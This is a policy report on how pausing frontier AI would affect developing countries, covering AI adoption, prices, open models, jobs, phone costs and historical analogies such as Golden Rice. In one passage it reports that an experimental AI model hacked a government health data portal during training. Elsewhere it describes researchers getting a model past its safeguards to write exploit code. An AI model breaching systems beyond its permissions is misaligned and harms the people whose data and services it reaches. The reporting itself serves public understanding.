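Cheap AI tools can only make up for lost aid if people use them. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates that 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in June 2026, compared with 16.2% in the Global South. A pause in frontier AI development would delay adoption by non-users there if they are waiting for better models, but it would change little for them at first if they lack a phone or an affordable data plan.

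### Who uses AI now

Microsoft counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. It starts with anonymous data from its own products and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. VietNamNet's *Việt Nam đứng sau một nước Đông Nam Á* gives Microsoft's estimates for South-East Asia, and iAfrica's *South Africa Leads Africa in Generative AI Adoption* gives those for Africa.

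| Place | Share of working-age people using generative AI | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | Second |
| Singapore | 64.3% | Second |
| Vietnam | 27.9% | Second |
| South Africa | 23.1% | First |
| Malaysia | 22.6% | Second |
| Philippines | 20.7% | Second |
| Indonesia | 14.8% | Second |
| Egypt | 14.8% | First |
| Nigeria | 10.1% | First |
| Kenya | 8.7% | First |
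| Uganda, Tanzania, Ethiopia | Below 8% | First |

People in Vietnam and Uganda can choose from largely the same AI models, so how advanced the best models are can't explain why people in Vietnam are more than three times as likely to use one.

Income explains part of the gap in AI use between countries. Anthropic found that a country with 1% more output per person tends to use Claude about 0.7% more, relative to its working-age population. At that rate, a country ten times richer would use it about five times as much. In an earlier Anthropic report, Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. But AI use in Vietnam has almost reached the Global North average even though the country is far poorer, so low income doesn't always mean low use. Being able to use AI in Vietnamese may have helped, since 89% of prompts to Google's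 Gemini from Vietnam are in that language.

All these numbers are rough. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) compares Microsoft's estimate that 8.7% of working-age Kenyans use AI with a survey in which 97.5% of online adults said they had used it in the past month. The survey leaves out people who are offline, but that could explain the whole gap only if about 9% of working-age Kenyans were online, and far more are. People who answer online surveys probably use AI more than other internet users, and Microsoft probably misses some use on phones. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* says Microsoft's measure still omits some newer AI services, and that adding them should raise China's figure most.

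User counts also don't measure how much people do with AI. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* shows that the relative growth in ChatGPT users since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia, though growth from a small base can look fast. But another OpenAI report found that people in leading countries use three times as much of its models' reasoning as people in lagging ones.

Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026. But the share of people using AI grew by about a quarter in both groups, so the North's rate has stayed at around 1.75 times the South's. If the South keeps adding about three percentage points a year, it will reach the North's mid-2025 level of 22.9% in the second half of 2028, about three years after the North did.

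### Readiness or better models

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) sets AI use beside some of the conditions for it:

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI use, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

These figures imply that about 31% of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the North's internet access, and newcomers were as likely to use AI as people already online, the South's rate of AI use would rise from 15.4% to 21%, closing nearly half of the gap. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people still offline tend to be poorer and less educated.

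Only 34% of people in the least developed countries were online in 2025, and internet use there was growing at 7.4% a year (ITU, 2025). Even if the share of people online grew that fast, these countries would need about nine years to reach the level of the Global South as a whole, much longer than a two-year halt to frontier training.

Most people who are offline live within range of a mobile network. ITU (2026) estimates that 97% of the world's population is within range of at least a 3G signal. But only 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone, and a basic monthly data plan in the least developed countries costs 6.1% of average income, about three times the usual target of 2%. Pham, in *GSMA warns rising smartphone costs could widen global AI divide*, cites an estimate by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, that 3.1 billion people are offline despite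 living within mobile broadband coverage. This exceeds ITU's total of 2 billion people offline, probably because GSMA counts only mobile internet use. On either count, lack of a phone, high prices and limited skills keep more people offline than lack of coverage does.

Africa's shortage of data centres affects pupils less than developers, because a chatbot running on a server in Europe can answer a pupil with a barely noticeable delay. The shortage also affects health ministries that want to keep patient records in the country, since they need a local server.

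There is also evidence that better models bring in new users. Microsoft reports that South Korea's adoption rate rose by about five points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. In Japan, use grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI's models had already improved on a standard knowledge test in Japanese, from about 50% correct answers in 2023 to about 80% in 2024. Better language skills are a plausible explanation for the growth, because Koreans and Japanese already had electricity, phones and fast connections, and the models' weakness in their languages was one of the few obstacles left. But Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in this explanation, and new government policies took effect in Japan at the same time.

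Poorer countries may benefit in the same way. AI use grew by 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia over the same period. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, use AI less than expected given their income and internet access.

This fits the rule that people benefit from a technology only when both the technology and their country are ready. Most people in the least developed countries are held back more by their country's lack of readiness than by the technology, but a Malawian who has a smartphone and speaks mainly Chichewa may be limited more by how well the model handles that language.

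### How the frontier gets cheaper

New AI capabilities start out expensive and reach people with little money partly because the price of a given level of ability falls. It falls as engineers find better ways to train models, use large models to teach small ones, and run both on more efficient chips. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022. By October 2024, the cheapest such model cost 7 cents per million tokens.

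For simple text questions, the price of AI is almost no longer an obstacle. If a pupil asked a chatbot 20 questions a day, at 1,000 tokens per exchange, a year of use would cost $146 at the 2022 price and 51 cents at the 2024 price. If average income in her country is $1,000 a year, a typical data plan for the least developed countries would cost her $61 a year. Making the model free would save her 51 cents, while cutting the price of the data plan to the target of 2% of average income would save her $41.

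Price is still an obstacle for agents that work for hours and use millions of tokens on one task. If such a task costs $10 today and the price falls tenfold each year, it will cost 10 cents in two years. A small firm in Dhaka that can't afford the agent now could then use it every day.

The other route is open-weight models, which follow the leading developers' closed models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models are on average three months behind the most capable models. On its capabilities index, the gap is about the same size as that between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

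Open models appear to lag further behind on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests may better predict how it will perform in a clinic. Even a ten-month lag is shorter than the three-year delay in AI use between North and South.

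*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open models, which carry no per-use fee. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, developers worldwide have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and 83,000 derived from Google's models.

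Munga argues that these developers choose models because they suit their needs, not because they are Chinese. In Uganda, the developers of the multilingual model Sunflower built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about as much to train but need less compute to run and fit on phones. They can also learn speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read. A three-month lag at the frontier hardly affects such a choice.

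### What each kind of pause would do to prices and open models

**A halt only for the leaders** would leave both routes open. If everyone else could continue up to the leaders' level, the best open models would roughly catch up within months. Distillation would help, because other companies could keep training on the outputs of the leaders' last models. People who use open models would notice no change for about the first three months, since those models would still be reaching levels the leaders had already passed. After that, they would miss out on further progress like everyone else.

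She might lose less if only American companies stopped. Chinese companies could pass the American level and publish the results, but they would then advance more slowly because they would have no stronger model to learn from.

**A halt that also covers efficiency research** would do more harm to poor users. People who want a halt to remain effective still have a good reason to restrict this research, because the same discovery that makes today's model cheaper to train can also produce a stronger model for the same budget. A cap on compute therefore gets weaker every year as methods improve.

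The pupil with the 51-cent chatbot would lose almost nothing from this. The firm in Dhaka could wait years for an agent it can afford, because only cheaper chips and competition between companies would still lower the price. Sunflower's makers would also be held back, because models that fit on a phone depend on this kind of research.

**A ban on open releases** could not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Sunflower would keep working, but its makers would have no new open models to build on. To use a newer model, they would have to pay for each use of a closed one in foreign currency and accept that its owner or a government could cut them off, as happened to users abroad in June 2026. If only the United States imposed the ban, many developers would presumably use more Chinese models.

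The ban would affect developers first. Many users in poor countries reach AI through free closed chatbots such as ChatGPT, which would remain available. The safety argument for a ban is serious, because nobody can withdraw a published model that turns out to be dangerous, and users can remove its safeguards. But that argument is about the most capable models, so a ban could start at a high level of capability and still allow the phone-sized models that Sunflower's makers wanted.

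Pacing AI development would slow both routes but keep them open. Prices for existing AI abilities could keep falling, while new abilities would arrive later for everyone.

### Would poor countries catch up?

Supporters of a pause can argue that it gives poor countries time to catch up. Suppose people in a rich country get each new model immediately and people in a poor country get it three years later. During a two-year halt, the rich country gets nothing new while older models keep arriving in the poor one, so the gap shrinks from three years of progress to one.

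The gap stays at one year for another year after the halt ends, because the poor country is still receiving the last models released before the halt. For the next two years it receives no new models, because none were released during the halt, and the gap grows again. Five years after the halt began, the poor country is again three years behind, and both countries have made two years' less progress than they would have without the halt.

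In this example, the pause narrows the gap only temporarily, and only by holding back the rich country. Nobody in the poor country gets a model sooner. The gap stays smaller only if the three-year delay gets shorter, for instance through cheaper data plans or trained teachers. Governments could shorten the delay without a pause, but the rich country would keep advancing in the meantime.

For countries that build their own models, such as India and the United Arab Emirates, the risk is that a pause would protect the leading companies from competition. The New Indian Express warned that requiring a licence for each new capability could do this. A ban on distillation or a high fixed cost for safety checks could have the same effect. The leading companies would also keep their chips, customers and unreleased models, and could build data centres during the pause to use once it ended.

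Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-term future depends more on economics than on technical ability. A halt could weaken the leading developers financially. Once a free model is as good as a paid one, customers have less reason to pay, and the leaders could not win them back with a better product until the halt ended. But investors might also lose interest in the developers behind them if the rules barred those developers from ever overtaking the leaders.

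Developers of open models have narrowed the gap with leading companies before without a pause. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that open models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after its release, and came within two points of GPT-4o's score in December 2024, seven months after its release. Their developers learned from published research and from the leaders' models, and published their own work for others to build on. A pause that allowed these practices would probably help those developers close the rest of the gap, but one that restricted the practices would be more likely to preserve the leaders' advantage, even if it applied to every company equally.

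## Costs that rapid AI development already puts on developing countries

Open models are free to download, but the phones people need to use them are getting more expensive, partly because AI data centres are buying so much of the world's supply of memory chips. In India, the big software companies are hiring far fewer graduates as AI takes over routine coding. A slowdown in AI development might help the people affected, but only if it addresses the cause of their problem.

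### Fewer first jobs in India

India's IT and office-services industry earned about $315 billion in the year to March 2026, according to CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*. Its companies used to hire large numbers of graduates, start them on testing, maintenance and basic coding, and later move them to harder work. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that this way of hiring also served as the country's training system.

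Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of the largest of these companies, hired more than 110,000 engineering graduates in the year to March 2022 and fewer than half as many four years later. CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs* reports that Infosys hired about 80% fewer graduates in the year to March 2025 than three years earlier.

India's IT industry as a whole still added about 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, slightly more than the year before, according to an estimate by its trade association, Nasscom, reported in Business Today's *IT industry likely to hire 135,000 employees in FY26, projects Nasscom*. Much of the increase came from centres that multinational companies run in India for their own use. The losses fall mainly on graduates who never got a job, so few of them appear as layoffs.

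AI can't explain all of this. The figures for TCS and Infosys start from the hiring boom after the pandemic, and The Week's *From IT to construction* (2026) attributes the cuts to over-hiring in those years as well as automation. Infosys had made its cut by March 2025, when AI agents could do little programming on their own. According to Outlook Business' *India Inc's Fresher Hiring Sees Steep Drop amid AI Adoption*, people aged 30 or under made up at least two-thirds of Infosys' workforce until 2018 and make up about half now, so the decline began years before ChatGPT.

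Outlook Business also mentions that fewer people resign in a weak job market. A company of 300,000 that loses 15% of its staff in a year instead of 25% needs 30,000 fewer recruits to stay the same size, whether or not it uses AI.

The pattern across types of work does point to AI as a cause. A Nasscom report in November 2026 found that AI was shrinking the market for software maintenance and call centres by automating routine tasks, while cheaper development was bringing in smaller clients who could not afford custom software before. ETV Bharat's *AI May Shrink Traditional IT Maintenance, Call Centre Markets, Impact Hiring* (2026) reported that revenue no longer rises in step with headcount. In August, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported that demand for technology work had risen by 10% in a year even as entry-level IT roles declined, whereas an ordinary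 slump would probably have reduced both.

Some data don't fit this pattern. AI can also do much of the work in office services, but hiring of newcomers there was more than 30% higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, according to *India IT sector shifts to selective hiring as AI reshapes job roles* in The New Indian Express.

An economist could isolate AI's effect by comparing jobs that AI can do with similar jobs that it can't, before and after the tools arrived. India's main labour-force survey isn't designed for this, as Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India told CNA. AI is probably a growing cause of the shortage of first jobs, but these hiring figures don't measure how much it contributes.

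### Call centres in the Philippines

SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI* reports that Philippine contact centres and related services employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, and that their industry body expects 1.73 million in 2026. The wider outsourcing industry was still adding jobs in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Industry leaders say such figures disprove the idea that AI destroys jobs.

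Call-centre employment depends on how much work clients send and how much of it people still do. William Emmanuel Yu, a software executive, estimates in Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry* that AI has already automated about 25% of call-centre activities. If that share rose to 30%, people would do 70% of the work instead of 75%, and clients would have to send about 7% more work to keep everyone employed. So far, demand seems to have grown fast enough to make up for automation.

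The Philippine outsourcing industry may not keep adding jobs as it has. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that export revenue is still rising while job growth slows. The industry planned to employ 2.3 million workers by 2028, but it expects nearly 1.97 million in 2026, according to SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026*. Reaching the target would require growth of 8% a year, twice the 2025 rate. Davao Today quotes one company's projection of a net loss of 300,000 jobs over five years, about 16% of the total, but gives no method for it.

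Those who keep their jobs may have to work faster. Call-centre agents now have 170 seconds for some tasks that used to be allotted 200, so they must complete 18% more of them an hour. Software monitors their tone of voice as they work.

### Would a pause protect these jobs?

Suppose a pause in frontier training begins when existing models can handle half of a call centre's work, but clients have handed over only a quarter and are adding ten percentage points a year. Clients would take two and a half years to hand over the rest of the work those models can do, so a two-year pause would end before then and save no jobs.

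A pause would help more if clients are holding back on AI agents until they make fewer mistakes. It would also take effect sooner in programming, where companies adopt new models quickly. But Indian companies already face pressure from clients who expect faster work at a lower price, Ghosh says, and those clients can switch to a foreign competitor or do the work themselves with AI. Limiting the use of AI in customer service would protect more call-centre jobs than a halt to training AI models, but the clients' countries would have to impose the limit.

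A pause could give universities time to catch up. A student who starts a four-year engineering degree now will graduate at the end of 2030, and with a pause, a curriculum planned around today's models would be less out of date by then. She would still need an employer willing to train her. In an Oliver Wyman survey quoted by CNA, about 45% of managers in India said AI was taking over tasks that junior staff used to learn from.

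### How data centres make phones dearer

AI servers need far more memory than phones or laptops. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three biggest memory makers, have therefore moved production from ordinary memory to the kinds that data centres use, which earn them more. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), by the market research firm IDC, explains that silicon used for memory in AI chips is no longer available for memory in phones.

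By August 2026, memory cost phone makers about four times as much as a year earlier, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). Memory makes up 15 to 20% of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone. If memory was 15% of that cost and its price quadrupled, the parts together would cost 45% more. Makers of cheap phones have almost no profit margin to absorb such an increase, so they raise prices, put in less memory or stop making the phone.

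In December 2026, IDC forecast that shipments of phones priced under $200 would fall by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC also expects the average price of a phone to reach $682, with no relief before the second half of 2028.

IDC has revised its 2026 forecasts several times, in both directions, so the exact numbers may change again. Another research firm, Counterpoint, expects total phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, about half the decline IDC expects, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

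Africa depends heavily on cheap phones. In 2025, 81% of the smartphones shipped there cost less than $200, according to EMSNow's *Omdia*. In the second quarter of 2026, shipments of phones under $100 fell by 34%, or almost 3 million devices, and the average smartphone price rose by $41 to $202, according to Cyprus Mail's *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026). For someone who earns $1,000 a year, $41 is about two weeks' income. Total shipments fell by 15% in Kenya and 26% in Egypt, but rose by 17% in South Africa, where people have more money to spend.

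Even before most of these increases, the cheapest phone with internet access cost the poorest fifth of people in Sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income, according to ITWeb's *AI boom threatens smartphone affordability*. If its price rose by half, it would cost them more than a month's income. Phone companies and African mobile operators had planned to test a $40 smartphone in six countries in 2026, but GSMA's *Pioneering Affordable Access in Africa* (2026) warns that memory prices are making it harder to get the price of a phone down to $30 to $40.

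These figures cover only new phones, so they overstate the number of people who lose access. Many owners will keep their old phones longer, and others will buy used ones. People who have never had a smartphone are the most likely to stay offline, and no one yet knows how many of them have put off buying one because of the shortage.

Cheap phones with less memory are also less able to run small AI models. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte per parameter, takes up about 2 gigabytes of a phone's working memory. The data centres that train large models are therefore making it harder to run small ones where there is no internet connection.

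AI isn't the only reason for the higher prices. IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026) also cites the war between the United States and Iran, which raised the cost of oil and transport. Taxes and import duties add as much as 30% to the price of a basic phone in some countries, according to NTU (2026). Where they add 30%, abolishing them would cut the price by 23%. As of March 2026, none of the six countries chosen for the $40 phone had promised to reduce them.

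### Which pauses would make memory cheaper

A cap on all compute would help phone buyers most, because companies would need less memory for new data centres. A halt to training alone would help less, since companies could use the same servers to run existing models for more customers. Limits on releasing or accessing models might not reduce memory orders at all.

Even a strict cap would take time to ease the memory shortage. Some cloud companies have secured their memory supplies until 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage*. Memory built for AI chips doesn't fit into a phone, and factories need time to switch products. A two-year cap that began in January 2027 would end in January 2029, a few months after IDC expects the shortage to ease anyway.

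A pause could also lead memory makers to cancel the factories due to open in 2028, if they expected orders to collapse. Phone buyers would then face another shortage once the pause ended. If the Kenyan government wants cheaper phones next year, cutting its own taxes on them would work better than a pause.

### Danger from AI that other countries build

CNA reports that an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal during internal training. Australians had no say over that training run. Health ministries in poorer countries face the same danger, and often have fewer people to notice and repair the damage. A halt to frontier training could have prevented this incident, but a limit on releasing finished models would not have.

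Crime committed with finished AI models may also harm developing countries. In *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah argues that countries across the Global South may suffer a disproportionate share of fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. He cites an analysis that Anthropic published in June 2026 of criminals using Claude for increasingly complex parts of cyberattacks. His argument is plausible, but he gives no figures for losses.

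In 2016 hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. A police investigator told Reuters that the bank had no firewall and used second-hand network equipment that cost $10. The thieves didn't need AI, but an AI system that can search thousands of institutions for such weaknesses would make similar thefts easier to attempt.

A pause could give potential victims of AI-enabled crime time to prepare, although criminals would still have today's models. Suppose a new method of attack would reach criminals in 2028, and a bank in Dhaka will not have adequate defences until 2031. A two-year pause that delayed the method until 2030 would cut the bank's exposure from three years to one, provided the bank kept improving its defences at the same speed.

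Limiting access to the best AI models could leave banks in developing countries more exposed to attack. A model that can find a way into a bank's computers can also help the bank's engineers find it first. If only American companies may use the best model, a bank in Dhaka has to defend itself with a weaker one, while criminals may steal access to the best one or use an open model a few months later.

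Loss of control over AI would be far worse than any theft. If AI killed everyone, 6.8 billion of the dead, more than four in five, would be people in low- and middle-income countries. If a pause lowered that risk by one hundredth of a percentage point, it would save 680,000 lives in those countries on average. That is more than the 120,000 malaria deaths in the example of a vaccine delayed by two years.

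This calculation can justify almost any pause, because nobody can measure a change in risk that small. A badly designed pause might raise the risk. But people in poor countries have as much to lose from such a disaster as anyone else, and they have almost no influence over the companies that might cause it.

### Data work, electricity, water and minerals

AI companies pay people to label examples and to rate or correct a model's answers. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. A halt to training would reduce demand for such work, which would spare some people harmful material but also take away their income. Better pay and psychological care would help them more.

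Data centres can compete with their neighbours for electricity and water. In 2024 a court in Chile told Google to reconsider a planned data centre in Santiago because of its possible effect on the city's water. Pausing training might bring little relief unless it also slowed data centre construction. Local rules on cooling and water use would address the problem directly, with or without a pause.

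Other people earn their living from building data centres. If compute were capped, builders and technicians in Johor would lose some of their work, and the Malaysian state could lose investment. Malaysia also packages and tests about 13% of the world's chips, though many go into cars and household devices. Copper miners in Chile and Zambia would probably lose less, because data centres use only a small share of the world's copper.

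The same cap could help workers who assemble phones in India and Vietnam, if it left more memory chips for phone makers. In the Philippines, which exports both chips and call-centre services, it might protect call-centre jobs in Manila but eliminate jobs in the chip factories south of the city.

| Group | Channel | Likely effect of a slowdown | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates looking for a first IT job in India | AI does routine coding and testing | Small gain, mostly after the first years | Strong for the fall in hiring; weak for AI's share of it |
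| Call-centre workers in the Philippines | AI answers customers | Little or no gain from a short halt to training | Moderate: employment still grew in 2025, but growth is slowing |
| People buying their first smartphone | Data centres take memory chips | Gain under a cap on compute, with a delay; little under other pauses | Strong for prices; weak for how fast a cap would lower them |
| Banks, ministries and their customers | Criminals use AI for fraud and cyberattacks | Gain if they use the time to improve their defences; loss if they are shut out of the best models | Weak: cases, but few figures on losses |
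| Everyone | AI escapes human control | Possibly a very large gain | Recent incidents and expert judgement; nobody can measure the probability |
| Data workers | Companies buy labels and ratings | Loss of income, less exposure to harmful material | Weak: mostly press reports |
| People living near data centres | Competition for power and water | Gain if construction slows | Moderate in single places; weak for whole countries |
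| Data-centre builders and chip-assembly workers | Construction and orders | Loss under a cap on compute | Moderate for the direction; weak for the size |
| Phone-assembly workers | Memory for new phones | Possible gain under a cap on compute | Weak: inferred from the shortage |
| Copper miners | Demand from new data centres | Small loss under a cap on compute | Weak |

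## Cases in which a technology was restricted or delayed

How much any group gains or loses from a pause also depends on whether governments lift a two-year limit on time or let it run for ten years, and whether they compensate the countries that lose by it. No government has yet paused frontier AI development, so the closest evidence comes from a short ban on foreigners using two AI models, long disputes over genetically modified crops, and the treaties on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons.

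### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government closed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to foreigners, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The models had been released three days earlier. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch both models off for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

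A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the letter as the first known use of American export controls on a specific frontier model.

The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable's safeguards. They had Fable point out flaws in software and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic repeated the test on other models and found that several weaker ones could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreign attackers could get elsewhere whatever the order kept from them, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

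American organisations regained access first, when the US government let a group of them use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

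Users in Africa and Asia lost little. Fable had been public for three days, and few institutions anywhere depended on it, as Yasmine Abdillahi wrote for the Atlantic Council. Anthropic's older models kept working. A clinic like Penda's in Nairobi, whose tool ran on an older OpenAI model, would not have been affected.

A longer ban would probably have hurt exporters of IT services more than clinics. National Law Review warned that the controls could also cover foreigners who reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or software that sends requests automatically. An American bank that builds Fable into its systems might then have to bar its contractors in Bangalore from using those systems. No company had to do this in June, because Anthropic cut off access for Americans as well.

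African governments learned of the order from the news. Abdillahi mainly worries that Washington could issue another such order overnight, once hospitals and banks depend on these models, and that they would have nowhere to appeal. Hosting the models on African servers would not fully protect them, because American export law applies to the company and the technology wherever the servers are. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

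Abdillahi compares the episode with the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and American companies sold weakened versions of their security products abroad. Those controls gave way after free software made them hard to enforce, customers demanded better products and European governments jointly pushed for change. African countries benefited without having shaped the outcome. Open models could make controls hard to enforce this time, as free software did then, although they trail the best closed models.

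The suspension shows how quickly one government can cut off the rest of the world. It is weak evidence about a pause in development, because Anthropic could keep training new models throughout.

### Golden Rice

Disputes over genetically modified (GM) crops have lasted long enough for economists to estimate the losses caused by delay. The best-known case is Golden Rice, which has two added genes that allow its grain to produce beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Ordinary rice makes beta-carotene in its leaves but not in the grain. A lack of vitamin A can blind children and leaves them more likely to die of common infections.

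In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that India lost 1.4 million years of healthy life because Golden Rice was delayed by ten years. They calculated that the rice would save about 5.6 million healthy years if India introduced it in 2002, with future years discounted at 3%, and subtracted the 4.1 million it would save if India started in 2012. By the same method, a two-year delay would have meant a loss of about 320,000 healthy years.

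The estimate is based on a pessimistic scenario for how well the rice would work, so it is conservative in that respect. It is much less conservative about the starting date, because it assumes that farmers could have had the seed in 2002. If a variety fit for Indian fields would not have existed before 2012 even under lenient rules, the delay in approval did no harm between 2002 and 2012.

The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call the 2002 date "silly", according to Washington University in St. Louis' *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers*. They point out that as late as 2017, the institute breeding Golden Rice said it still had to develop varieties suitable for Asia. In their 2016 paper *Disembedding grain*, they explain that breeders struggled to breed the Golden Rice trait into plants that yielded well in the Philippines, the only country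 where release was then in sight.

*Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016), a reply to critics, argues that regulation was one reason the breeding was slow. Regulators approve each genetic insertion separately, and each approval is expensive. Breeders therefore crossed a single insertion into local varieties instead of trying many insertions at once and keeping the best. This is a fair point, but it shows only that looser rules would have made the seed available some unknown number of years earlier, not that it would have been available in 2002.

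Critics also argue that other remedies work. The Philippines halved its rate of childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes. Wesseler and Zilberman answer that India had no prospect of similar success and that the alternatives are likely to cost more. Golden Rice would not have reached every child. Stone's team surveyed and interviewed more than 115 Philippine rice farmers, and he concluded that most commercial farmers wouldn't plant it. Many families with deficient children have no rice land, and those in the mountains grow different varieties.

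A newer estimate by Abi Olvera puts the toll at 106,000 child deaths in 11 countries. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) blames all of them on Greenpeace and its allies, without accounting for the breeding problems. The article also relies on a World Health Organization estimate from the 1990s that up to 500,000 children go blind each year from vitamin A deficiency. Far fewer children die of the deficiency today.

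In July 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for planting. Fourteen opponents, including Greenpeace, went to court. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views, and barred commercial planting until government agencies submitted proof of safety, according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. The Supreme Court was still reviewing the ruling in December 2025 (Manila Bulletin, 2025).

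In April 2026 the authorities approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). The farmers' network MASIPAG wants that one suspended too. It blames malnutrition on poverty and falling real wages, and fears that farmers will go into debt to buy corporate-owned seed, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice*.

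An AI pause with a condition like the court's could last indefinitely. "Until the agencies prove it safe" sets no end date, and a judge who sees scientists disagree can always ask for more proof. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe has a similarly open-ended condition.

### Modified crops in Africa

Several African governments were slow to allow genetically modified (GM) crops, and some refused to test them. Uganda rejected field trials of GM cotton and maize in 2000, partly because it had no national policy on biotechnology. Kenya banned the import and planting of all GM crops in 2012. Its cabinet lifted the ban ten years later, but lawsuits continued to delay the planting of pest-resistant maize.

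*Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart et al., 2017) estimates that one more year of delay for a cowpea in Nigeria that resists a caterpillar called the pod borer would lead to losses of $33 million to $46 million and between 100 and 3,000 deaths. About $28 million of the financial loss comes from lost income and higher food prices, and the rest from stunted growth in children. The estimate of deaths varies thirtyfold because little was known about how many farmers would plant the crop, how quickly they would adopt it, and how much a better harvest reduces malnutrition. Nigeria approved the cowpea in 2019, about two years after its developers had hoped to have seed ready.

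Wesseler and colleagues put the cost of a one-year delay to pest-resistant maize in Kenya at $22 million to $50 million. The Breakthrough Institute's *Genetically Modified Crops in Kenya* (Kovak, Ochugboju and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of a five-year delay to genetically modified maize, cotton and potatoes at $157 million, or roughly 57 cents per Kenyan a year. Maize accounts for $67 million of that total, or about $13 million a year, which is lower than the earlier estimate.

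Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote GM crops, so one might have expected a higher figure. Their starting date is again open to question, but it has a firmer basis than the 2002 date for Golden Rice, which relied on breeders' hopes. Alliance for Science's *Price of fear* (2024) explains that they assume farmers could have planted the maize in 2019, because field trials were complete and the seed was ready.

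Governments and courts in the countries concerned made the decisions in all these cases, although foreign campaigners influenced some of them. The restrictions and delays harmed farmers and children with poor diets, and nobody compensated them. Kenya's government can reverse its decision about maize if it thinks it made a mistake, but it couldn't reverse an AI pause agreed between the United States and China.

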